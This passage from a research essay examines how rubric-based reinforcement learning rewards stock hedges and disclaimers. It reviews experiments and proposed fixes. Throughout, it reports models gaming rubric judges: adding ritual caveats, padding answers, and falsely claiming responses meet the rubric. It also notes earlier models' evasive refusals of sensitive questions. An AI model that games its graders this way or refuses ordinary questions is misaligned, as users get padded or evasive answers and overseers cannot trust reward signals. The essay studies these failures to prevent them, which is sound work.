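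Another fix is to give the outcome more points. Gunjal and colleagues advise that factual correctness must outweigh criteria such as stylistic clarity. In the example, the recommendation has to be worth more than the three phrases combined. At 20 points, the plain recommendation scores 0.57 and the evasive answer 0.43. But a heavier weight has no effect in a group where no answer meets the criterion. This may partly explain why tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help in the training experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

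Developers could also stop adding points. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric like an exam, in which criteria differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate good answers from poor ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures. This method can still favour the evasive answer, even though the plain recommendation meets the hardest criterion. If the recommendation has difficulty 1, the phrases have difficulty −1, all four criteria separate answers equally sharply, and quality follows a standard bell curve, the plain recommendation gets an estimated quality of about −0.75 and the evasive answer about 0.24. An examiner would likewise suspect a lucky guess from a candidate who solved the hardest problem and missed three easy ones. The method assumes that better answers are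 more likely to meet each criterion, but better answers aren't more likely to contain a stock phrase.

The simplest remedy may be to delete the criterion. *Rubricon* (2026) recommends leaving out basic criteria that any existing model would pass, which would remove many requests for a disclaimer. It also recommends leaving out subjective or complex criteria that a simple judge can't grade reliably, which would remove many of the conditional ones. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests a criterion more directly. It writes the best answer it can that fails the criterion, makes a minimal edit so that the answer passes, and compares the two. For the care question, that means writing a good committed reply, adding a paragraph on the other side's view, and asking whether the reply got better. If it didn't, the criterion is deleted. The result depends on whether whoever compares the two replies likes balanced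 paragraphs for their own sake.

### Questions without an answer key

The share of points that stock phrases can earn depends on what else is in the rubric. Adding a 5-point criterion for a referral to the 23-point bicarbonate rubric would make the referral phrase worth 18% of the total. In the care example, the three phrases are worth 60% of the total, and they would be worth 100% if the rubric left out the recommendation.

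Rubric writers have good reasons to leave out a criterion for a "sound recommendation". Sensible people disagree about whether to move the mother, so the judge would have to take a side or assess the reasoning, and standard advice favours items that a grader can check without such judgment. Writers can easily agree that the answer should mention both the mother's wishes and the brother's fears. Rubrics for moral, political and family questions therefore probably have more criteria about procedure and fewer about outcome, so a stock phrase competes with few other ways to score.

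The claim that a stock phrase can be the easiest way to score is an inference from how rubrics work, and it may not always hold. On some contested questions, the right answer is to set out the main views fairly, just as the right answer to crushing chest pain is a referral. In those cases, the criterion rewards content. A judge that can't tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one might also credit any definite recommendation. Committing would then be as easy as hedging, and training could teach a model to sound confident.

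The likelihood ratio is also harder to apply, because nobody can sort the answers into right and wrong. A researcher could instead check whether the model hedges more in cases where experienced advisers disagree than in cases where they agree.

The lack of an answer key does not reliably predict damage either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained models in four areas and measured how well their answers suited the request. Scores on this measure fell most in medicine and rose in writing. The paper does not settle why writing improved, but suggests that models trained on writing may work extra material into the text, while other models add it at the end.

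## What models learned when disclaimers earned points

Stock phrases appeared in trained models before developers wrote rubrics for individual questions. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes training an assistant to be harmless with written principles instead of human judgments of harm. For each provocative prompt, a feedback model read two answers and one of sixteen principles, drawn at random, and picked the less harmful answer. Its choices helped train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

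Too much of this training made the assistant harsh, or led it to add reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies of this kind. In one printed example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The assistant plainly rejects the idea, then adds reassurance that would fit almost any question, telling the user that they are worthy exactly as they are and offering to listen if they want to talk.

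The paper gives examples but doesn't count how often this happened. It also reports only impressions of how well the remedies worked. These included rewriting the principles to discourage over-reaction and capping the feedback model's confidence in each choice. The principles were general and carried no points, so this is a precedent for the effect of rubrics but doesn't test it.

Anthropic's earlier models, trained on people's comparisons of answers, had already learned a different formula, often meeting sensitive questions with "I can't answer that". *Constitutional AI* attributes this to the instructions, which asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal is completely harmless. Shan and Shao cite the paper as a case of "criterion bleeding", in which a model satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, and illustrate it with a refusal, "I cannot assist with that".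 But in *Constitutional AI*, the refusals came from the models trained on human preferences. The models trained on principles were "virtually never evasive", and their boilerplate consisted of reassurance.

### Four training runs

The fullest measurements of rubric training come from Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in four separate runs. Two runs used medical questions (12,519 for training and 1,391 for testing) and two used science questions (19,806 and 2,201). Language models wrote the rubrics, which came from the RubricHub collection. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge model, supplied the rewards for one run, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, supplied them for the other. All other settings were identical.

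Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel that graded answers but never supplied rewards. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. In a separate check, the panel matched medical and science experts' verdicts on single criteria about as well as human graders match one another on similar benchmarks.

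Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 in 200 updates, then slipped to 0.277 by update 450, although its training reward was still rising. The medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316.

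About half of the wrong credits went to answers that only partly met a requirement or loosely matched its topic. In another 17.9%, the judge credited a claim that the answer never made, because it could be inferred from the context. In 16.6%, the answer made the main statement but left out the reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion also required. This last error matters most for hedging. If a criterion asks the answer to recommend a drug and say who shouldn't take it, crediting the recommendation alone teaches the model that it can drop the caveat. Judge errors can therefore remove informative hedges as well as reward ritual ones. The published figures don't break the errors down by type of criterion, so they don't show how many involved disclaimers.

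Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without an outside judge. They give the model the rubric and have it write answers, then compare how probable those answers are under the model with and without the rubric. As the model learns to write such answers unprompted, the difference shrinks towards zero. This measure's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs. But it can't detect ritual disclaimers if the rubric asks for them, because learning to add them unprompted also shrinks the difference.

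### Which criteria the model learned to meet

The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B is the most useful for studying disclaimers, since judge errors distorted it less. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria from 500 of its prompts by what a judge has to check. The table shows each category's share of the total weight and how much of that weight the model's answers earned before and after training. Another 1.1% of the weight fitted no category.

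| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

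Scores on disclaimer criteria rose by about 35 percentage points, more than in any other category. These criteria made up 8.4% of the weight but accounted for just over a fifth of the total 13.5-point improvement. Specific statements made up nearly half the weight and accounted for slightly less than half of the improvement. Mentioning a topic improved more than listing items, which improved more than stating a particular fact. This order fits the argument that training favours whatever is easiest to add. Scores on the presence-based categories together rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while scores on the absence-based categories, correctness and avoiding faults, fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

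A model that added a referral to every answer would meet almost every criterion that asks for one. The trained model earned only 60.4% of the disclaimer points, so either it didn't always add a referral or many of the disclaimer criteria ask for a more specific warning.

The percentages also cover only questions whose rubrics ask for a disclaimer. Like the rate of hedging among wrong answers, they supply only half of a likelihood ratio. The other half is how often the model adds a disclaimer when the rubric doesn't ask for one. Suppose that rate was 5% before training. If it is now 10%, the model has mostly learned when to warn people. If it is 60%, the model has learned to warn people regardless of the question. Nobody graded whether each disclaimer was warranted, so the results fit both possibilities.

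It is also unclear how much of the increase the disclaimer criteria caused, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not do a second run without them. They describe their analysis of the categories as correlational.

Length is another possible explanation. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and a longer answer has more room for a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at eight points in training, because hard questions produce both fewer satisfied criteria and more errors, which would distort a comparison across questions. Within questions, the disclaimer score rose with length (a correlation of 0.42), more closely than the score for any other single category. It also rose with the number of false claims (0.19) but hardly at all with the proportion of claims that were false (0.03). Answers with more disclaimers tended to contain more mistakes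 because they contained more claims.

### Opposite verdicts from the same judges

The three panel models compared the trained and untrained versions of this model on the 500 prompts in two ways. In rubric-based judging, they checked both answers against the criteria. In rubric-free judging, they saw the question and the two answers, rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, and then gave an overall rating. They judged each pair in both orders, since judge models can favour the answer they see first.

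With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Leaving out ties, 432 prompts had a majority verdict both with and without the rubric. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of them, while the reverse happened on 8. The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the disagreement comes from what the judges had to look for, not from a difference in their ability.

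The table shows the average ratings from rubric-free judging, first for the medical prompts and then for HealthBench, where Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis.

| Quality, rated 1 to 7 | Medical, before | Medical, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
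| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, the safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61 even though the model met far more of the disclaimer criteria. The scoring instructions reward caveats, with a 4 for an answer missing important ones and a 7 for an answer with appropriate caveats and no harmful advice. Perhaps the judges saw little value in the added disclaimers, or new false statements cancelled out their benefit. The untrained model's rating was also already high, which left little room for improvement. The ratings aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they provide no evidence that the extra disclaimers made the answers safer.

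The fall in overall quality is less certain. The judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model, whose answers were about a third as long. No people took part in these comparisons, and the experts' labels had tested only whether the panel could apply single criteria correctly, not whether its overall ratings match what doctors or patients would prefer.

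Training with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, lowered the overall rating less than training with GPT-4o-mini did. In medicine, the rating fell by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively. Even the science model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which came closest to matching its untrained version, won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

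### HealthBench and other training runs

For the HealthBench analysis, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same trained model on different questions and criteria. Disclaimers carry 18.6% of the weight there, more than twice their share in the medical rubrics. The score for these criteria rose from 45.4% to 56.2%, again the largest gain of any category, though listing items gained almost as much, rising from 32.5% to 43.2%. Physicians wrote these criteria for specific conversations, so some of the gain probably came from advice the patients needed, but the safety rating hardly changed.

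The two kinds of judging also conflicted less. The panel's verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of 718 prompts, compared with 27.8% on the medical set. On a third of the HealthBench prompts, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that absence-based criteria make up 22.5% of HealthBench's weight, against 8.6% in the medical rubrics. That may help explain the smaller gains in rubric scores. It can't explain why the answers also grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, because HealthBench's criteria weren't used in training. A likelier reason is that the questions differed from those the model had trained on, so its new habits only partly carried over.

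Each of these configurations ran only once, so the figures don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Other experiments make a chance result less likely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* averaged its clinical consultation results over three repetitions and had judges from two model families compare answers without a rubric. One judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all of them. Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical rubrics with a different judge. Under the standard reward, the trained model beat its starting version in only 10.6% of comparisons on the medical test set and 22.1% on HealthBench. But their comparisons used Mahmoud and colleagues' judge instructions, so they don't show whether those instructions favour short answers too strongly.

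Evidence on larger models is thinner. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, using only GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The share of new credits that the panel rejected rose about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. They don't report disclaimers or overall quality for the larger models, which may behave differently.

A bigger limit on the evidence is that the breakdown of disclaimers covers only medical questions, which usually have facts to state and often a real reason to see a doctor. None of these runs trained a model on moral or political questions, where the usual stock phrase would be "there are many perspectives".

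Rubric training can also teach a phrase that no criterion requests. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on example answers and then on rubric rewards increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The judge could still give these responses high scores. After 600 updates, every response had full marks in 41.2% of the groups of eight responses. These claims are clearer evidence of ritual phrasing than the disclaimers are, because they never help the reader, while a referral sometimes does.

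### Saffron tea for depression

One published example suggests the opposite. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an even smaller open model, on 2,082 medical conversations. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a rubric for each conversation after it was given physicians' rubrics from similar HealthBench cases. The model was tested on HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 difficult cases whose rubrics DeepSeek-R1 was not given. Its overall score rose from 7.0 to 27.5 out of 100, and its score on the uncertainty theme from 12.2 to 32.2.

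In the example, a user asked for a definitive statement about saffron tea as a treatment for mild depression. The untrained model complied and overstated the evidence, including in a comparison with antidepressants. The trained model declined to be definitive, separated the limited evidence from claims about treatment, and recommended involving a clinician. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that rubric training can reward "calibrated hedging rather than simply longer or more agreeable answers".

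The paper prints four of the fifteen criteria. An answer loses 10 points for stating that saffron tea works as well as other antidepressants. It gains 8 for explaining that the tea may support mood but isn't enough by itself, 7 for discussing the trial evidence while preserving uncertainty, and 6 for recommending a professional before using saffron for depression. On these four criteria, the untrained model scored −10 and the trained model scored 21. A stock referral would earn at most 6 points, and "it can be hard to know what the future holds" would earn nothing. These criteria reward uncertainty about saffron in particular, which an informative hedge requires.

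The example is one of four that Wang and colleagues chose to illustrate their method, and they don't report how often the trained model's hedges suited the case. One question with an uncertain answer also can't show whether the model still gives a definite answer when the evidence is clear.

Other results in the same paper suggest that it sometimes doesn't. Wang and colleagues report that training tended to lengthen answers and "introduce defensive hedging". On 200 cases from HealthBench-Hard, the score for communication quality fell from 53.8 to 45.6, while the overall score rose from 8.0 to 19.1. They blame their rubrics' emphasis on negative criteria, such as those against false reassurance. They didn't train a comparison model without these criteria, but their explanation fits the earlier calculation in which penalties for bad advice pushed a weak model towards evasion. They consider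 the trade worthwhile, since missing a dangerous symptom is worse than writing too much, and they propose adding criteria against verbosity.

They also compared rubrics that DeepSeek-R1 wrote with and without physicians' rubrics to consult. Without them, its criteria were longer, and the longest were mostly padded with "formulaic safety boilerplate". Near-duplicates in other cases were also more common, at 1.29% of criteria compared with 0.08% when it had the physicians' examples. A model trained on the more generic rubrics scored 10.7 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 17.9 for one trained on the rubrics that drew on physicians' work. This is close to a controlled test of what the criteria contain, but it measures only a total score, so it doesn't show whether boilerplate in the rubrics led to boilerplate in the answers.

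In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model learned boilerplate through imitation, before rubric training began. They taught some versions of the model to copy answers from a larger medical model. When they set the learning rate too high, the model gave a patient with signs of internal bleeding a rigid 450-token template that ignored the clinical details. During the rubric training that followed, more than 72% of its sampled answers used the same template. Their rewards were so similar that the training procedure discarded most of them, so the model had little to learn from and rubric training couldn't remove the template.

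## Experiments that changed how the criteria are scored

Measuring a model before and after rubric training can't show which part of the training changed it. Several research groups have since changed one part of the reward and kept the rest, usually to stop models from exploiting it. Their fixes are also causal tests, because if the same criteria produce better answers when scored differently, the scoring was part of the problem. None of these groups counted ritual hedges or looked at moral questions separately, so applying their results to the daughter who asks whether to move her mother takes some arithmetic.

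### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives medical models two scores out of 100. Coverage is the score on the criteria for individual HealthBench conversations, the kind of figure that published work usually reports. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, written by practising clinicians and not used in training, for whether an answer makes the right decision for the person asking.

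Over three runs, training Qwen3-4B on the usual weighted sum raised its average coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut its average appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness of the larger Qwen3-8B fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 updates.

One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. The first requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second requires the answer either to ask for the facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care or to give advice for each likely situation. The second criterion therefore requires an informative hedge, one that identifies what the advice depends on.

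DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, judged both measures. It scored 0.62 on HealthBench's test of agreement with physicians, against 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a physician. The size of the fall depends on the judge, though. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the loss was 8.2 points instead of 28.1.

### Groups that earn points only when complete

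The paper blames the weighted sum. Its alternative, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups before training, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ (or avoids the fault it describes) and 0 if not. A language model also rewrites each group as a paragraph ending in a failure clause. An answer that meets the condition in this clause, such as delaying urgent care, loses all credit for the group.

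The researchers tested these rewards on edited answers before training anything. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points under the weighted sum but lowered it by 0.3 when the same criteria were in all-or-nothing groups. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test, the edit closest to an unnecessary referral, barely changed the score under the weighted sum (+0.3) but lowered it by 5.8 points under ProRubric. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the repaired reward by only 2.2 points, so it remained fairly insensitive to a missing decision.

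The table shows the results of training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with different rewards. The suitability criterion in the last two rows requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
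| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus suitability criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus suitability criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

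Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the loss. Giving one mark for the whole list did about as well as ProRubric, so the benefit comes from not rewarding criteria one at a time and doesn't depend on strict all-or-nothing scoring. Every version stayed well below the untrained model unless a drift penalty kept it from learning much. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the groups, whose points are still added together. When judging answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the untrained model's answer over ProRubric's in a third of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%.

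Whether grouping would stop a ritual hedge depends on which criteria are grouped together. The care rubric gives 10 points for a sound recommendation and 5 for each of the three phrases. If all four criteria form one group, the evasive answer falls from 0.60 to 0, which removes the reward for evasion. But the plain recommendation also falls from 0.40 to 0, and only the fully padded answer scores. For a model that makes a sound recommendation 30% of the time and always includes the other two phrases, adding a referral to every answer then raises the average score by 0.30, compared with 0.20 under the weighted sum. If the recommendation forms one group and the phrases another, the evasive answer and the plain recommendation keep their original scores.

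A failure clause can also force a model to hedge. In one training prompt, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points, and avoiding a single certain diagnosis earns 9 of them. In the ProRubric version, an answer that states a definite diagnosis loses a group of criteria worth 118 points. It loses another group, worth 20 points, if it "ends without a summary reinforcing the key safety message". Both conditions are sensible after a car crash. But in a rubric for a moral question, a similar clause against definite conclusions would penalize an answer that takes a position far more than the weighted sum did.

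The results outside medicine are more encouraging. On everyday dialogue, the weighted sum lowered the average score across four general criteria by 7.1 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged (−0.3). One of the four criteria, whether an answer separates supported claims from uncertainty, bears directly on informative hedging. The paper doesn't report that criterion separately, but the science scores allow an estimate by subtraction. On 100 science questions, the weighted sum lowered the four-criterion average by 12 to 13 points in each run. Scores fell by about 35 points for avoiding redundancy and by 14 to 18 for adapting to the user's context, and rose by 1 for answering the main request. The uncertainty score therefore changed by at most about five points in either direction. This suggests that the weighted sum made science answers more padded without much effect on how they handled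 uncertainty.

### Length, judge and data

The paper also tests other explanations for the collapse, including answer length. Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% but didn't change appropriateness, so the researchers conclude that length isn't the cause. However, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the three reinforcement-learning variants that came closest to the untrained model's appropriateness, all trained with a drift penalty, averaged under 5,000 characters per answer. The test rules out trimming as a fix, but it doesn't completely rule out length as a cause.

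The check on judges has a similar limit. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (a rank correlation of 0.84), but this only tests the choice of judge for the finished models. Every rubric-trained run used the same judge model for rewards, so the experiment can't show whether a better training judge would have prevented the fall. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger training judge reduced the damage considerably.

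One control used no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the model to imitate example answers, each the highest-scoring of six under a rubric, which raised its appropriateness score above the untrained model's, to 66.3. It also matched ProRubric on HealthBench, but it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, where ProRubric lost almost nothing. Rubrics apparently work for picking a good answer from a handful of ordinary ones, and the trouble starts when a model is optimized against them for hundreds of updates.

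### Dropping criteria at random

If boilerplate comes from the model searching for whatever satisfies the criteria, one remedy is to keep changing the criteria. In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues remove a random share of the criteria at each update, always keeping at least three, and score all sixteen answers to a prompt on those that remain. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

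They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, every 20 updates, had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to unfamiliar questions. With ordinary training on medicine, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points between its peak and update 600.

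Dropping about half the criteria slowed the decline. Averaged over updates 400 to 600, the stronger judge's score was 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 points higher in science than with ordinary training. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout (31.5% and 31.2% in medicine), so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. Dropping about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

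The medical gain may be noise. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of their medical settings, the 4-billion-parameter model with half its criteria dropped. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for ordinary training. The science gain at 8 billion parameters is more credible because it is more than twice the difference between those two runs.

Yang and colleagues argue that a stock template is a reliable strategy for a model when the criterion it satisfies counts at every update, but a poor one when that criterion counts only at some updates. Their breakdown by criterion partly supports this. In medicine, the share of context-awareness criteria that the stronger judge passed rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while the share for communication criteria barely changed. In science, the share for limitation criteria, which resemble requests for an informative caveat, rose from 52.4%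 to 64.8%. At 4 billion parameters, though, the share for limitation criteria did not improve.

The argument is weaker for a phrase that many rubrics request. The random choice of criteria differs from prompt to prompt, so at any update about half the rubrics asking for uncertainty still reward it. Yang and colleagues show algebraically that, before GRPO's final rescaling, dropout changes every answer's average advantage only by a constant factor. It also adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage comes from a single criterion. They present the link between that noise and the better scores as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

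The care rubric has only four criteria, so dropout can remove one at a time. If it removes the recommendation criterion, the evasive answer scores 1.0 and the plain recommendation scores 0. If it removes any of the phrase criteria, both score 0.50. The evasive answer never scores lower, so random dropping wouldn't teach the model to commit. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, which added between 0.8 and 2.8 points. One of their medical rubrics shows why this is needed, because four of its items cover the same explanation of a childhood elbow injury and one of those requires the exact words "ligament laxity". The three procedural criteria in the care rubric are worded differently, so this method probably wouldn't drop them together.

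Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, take the opposite approach and give more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. They report better rubric scores in 24 of 30 comparisons, and say training reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer updates. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, a simplified version of the method scored 27.0% with the stronger judge, below the 28.2% for ordinary training. This method would give no weight to a criterion that rewards a hedge every answer already contains, but it would give the most weight when half of the answers contain the hedge, which is when the habit is spreading.

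### Penalties for known tricks

A more direct method is to deduct points for specific tricks. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions and added criteria to the rubrics to discourage exploitation. Yang and colleagues describe these as a fixed set of negative criteria covering known failures. The model improved by 6.7 points on a benchmark of more than 1,600 prompts. The rubric writer and judge were also trained for the task and contributed to that gain, but He and colleagues report that separate experiments support the added criteria.

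Fixed penalties suit this kind of task because the benchmark deliberately leaves out prompts with ambiguous intent, and a request for a product description in exactly three bullet points never needs a caveat. In the care question, the same penalty would have to distinguish informative hedges from ritual ones. A fixed criterion can try to do this by penalizing caveats that would fit any question, but a weak judge may just count caveats. If the penalty lists particular phrases instead, the model can learn to hedge in other words.

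With the 25-point care rubric, deducting 5 points for stock caveats only brings the evasive answer level with the plain recommendation, at 0.40. The plain recommendation beats the fully padded one only if the deduction exceeds 15 points, the total the phrases earn. A developer in that position would do better to delete the criteria that reward the phrases.

### Repairing the rubric before training

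Developers can look for weaknesses in a rubric before a model finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *Rubric Dropout*, do this in *Rubric Armor* (2026). One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but still fails the user. A second model, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, decides whether the failure is real and serious. If it is, a third model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In their simplest example, the rubric requires only the capital of France, and the attacking answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The revised rubric also checks the location.

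On nine collections of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing out a bad answer. Repair added few criteria, raising the average from 4.36 to 4.66 in one benchmark.

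Repairing the rubrics also improved the trained models, but modestly. Models trained with repaired rubrics on 2,000 real user queries came first on 13 of 15 measures. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B's average score across five qualities was 35.3 before training, 36.0 after training with unrepaired rubrics and 37.9 after training with repaired ones.

Of these remedies, this one has the best chance of catching the stock answer about the care home, because an attacking model would write almost exactly that answer if asked for a useless reply that acknowledges uncertainty, gives several perspectives and suggests seeing a professional. The outcome then depends on the second model. *Rubric Armor* instructs it not to invent requirements or reject valid alternatives, and if it treats neutrality as proper in family matters, it would pass the stock answer and leave the rubric unchanged.

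The cycle also searches only for bad answers that pass, so it would miss a good answer that loses points. For example, a strict judge might fail the committed answer for giving the brother a single clause. The test in *Rubrics on Trial* covers these cases because it starts from a good answer that fails a criterion.

### A matched question where hedging is wrong

All of these methods change how much a hedge is worth, but none makes its worth depend on the case. A conditional criterion would, provided the training set also contains a similar question where hedging is wrong. None of the experiments above tested the proposal that follows.

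The first question is the original one, in which the mother wants to stay at home and her son wants her in a care home. In the second, her age, the two falls and the gas are the same, but the family's wishes differ:

> My mother is 83 and lives alone. She has fallen twice since the spring and left the gas on last week. She has visited a care home, likes it and wants to move in next month. Her doctor agrees and she can afford it. My brother wants me to talk her out of it, because the fees would use up the money he expects to inherit. Should I?

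The answer is no. Nobody knows why she left the gas on in this version either, but no explanation would turn the brother's inheritance into a good reason. The two rubrics would each contain one criterion about hedging, alongside the criteria for a sound recommendation:

| Question | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to stay | Identifies an unknown fact about this mother that could change the advice, and explains how. General remarks about how hard or personal the decision is do not count. | +5 |
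| She wants to go | Treats the matter as open, by giving the brother's wish similar weight, stating that there is no single right answer, or leaving the decision to a professional. | −5 |

Suppose a careless judge credits any hedge on the first question. A model that hedges on both questions earns 5 points on the first and loses 5 on the second, so it scores zero. A model that never hedges also scores zero, and a model that hedges only on the first question scores 5. With a careful judge, stock hedging on both questions loses 5 points overall. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the contrast between the questions can affect training only because the same model answers both. Training would make a stock phrase more likely on one question and less likely on the other, and only a hedge that depends on the facts would gain overall.

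If all sixteen answers to the second question hedge, the deduction cancels out and the model learns nothing from it, so a heavily hedging model might need to see the criterion in its prompt at first. The model might also learn that the word "inherit" calls for a firm answer, so the collection would also need open questions that mention inheritance. Somebody also has to decide which questions are clear. Experienced advisers could be asked separately, keeping only the pairs where they disagree about the first question and agree about the second.

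The judge is the biggest worry, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to providing evidence. Its suitability criterion also depends on the case, and adding it raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the weighted sum and by 6.3 under ProRubric. The researchers don't count it as part of their method, because it nearly matches what the test measures. The training judge also applied it crudely. It rejected 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, 57.1% after the researchers deleted the key sentence, and 81.7% after they added terms from the rubric, so it reacted far more to extra material than to a missing decision. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the rejected untrained answers and found about half of the rejections unwarranted. A judge like that might enforce the second criterion in the table by penalizing long answers.

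A fair test would be to train the same model three times on the same pairs of questions, once with the bare criterion "acknowledges uncertainty", once with the two conditional criteria and once with no criterion about hedging. Researchers would then count hedges in the answers to new pairs, separately for the open and the clear questions, and check whether the recommendations were still sound. If only the model trained on the bare criterion hedged equally on both kinds of question, that would be direct evidence that the criterion's wording produces ritual hedging.

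## How judge models and reward models score hedged answers

A stock phrase earns points only if the grader accepts it. Studies of how reward models and judge models score hedging seem to conflict. Some graders mark down answers that admit doubt, while others favour vague answers more than people do.

### The cost of "I'm not sure"

Early evidence suggested that preference training would teach models to hedge too little. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They paired questions about capital cities with 30 short openings that language models often use, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86.

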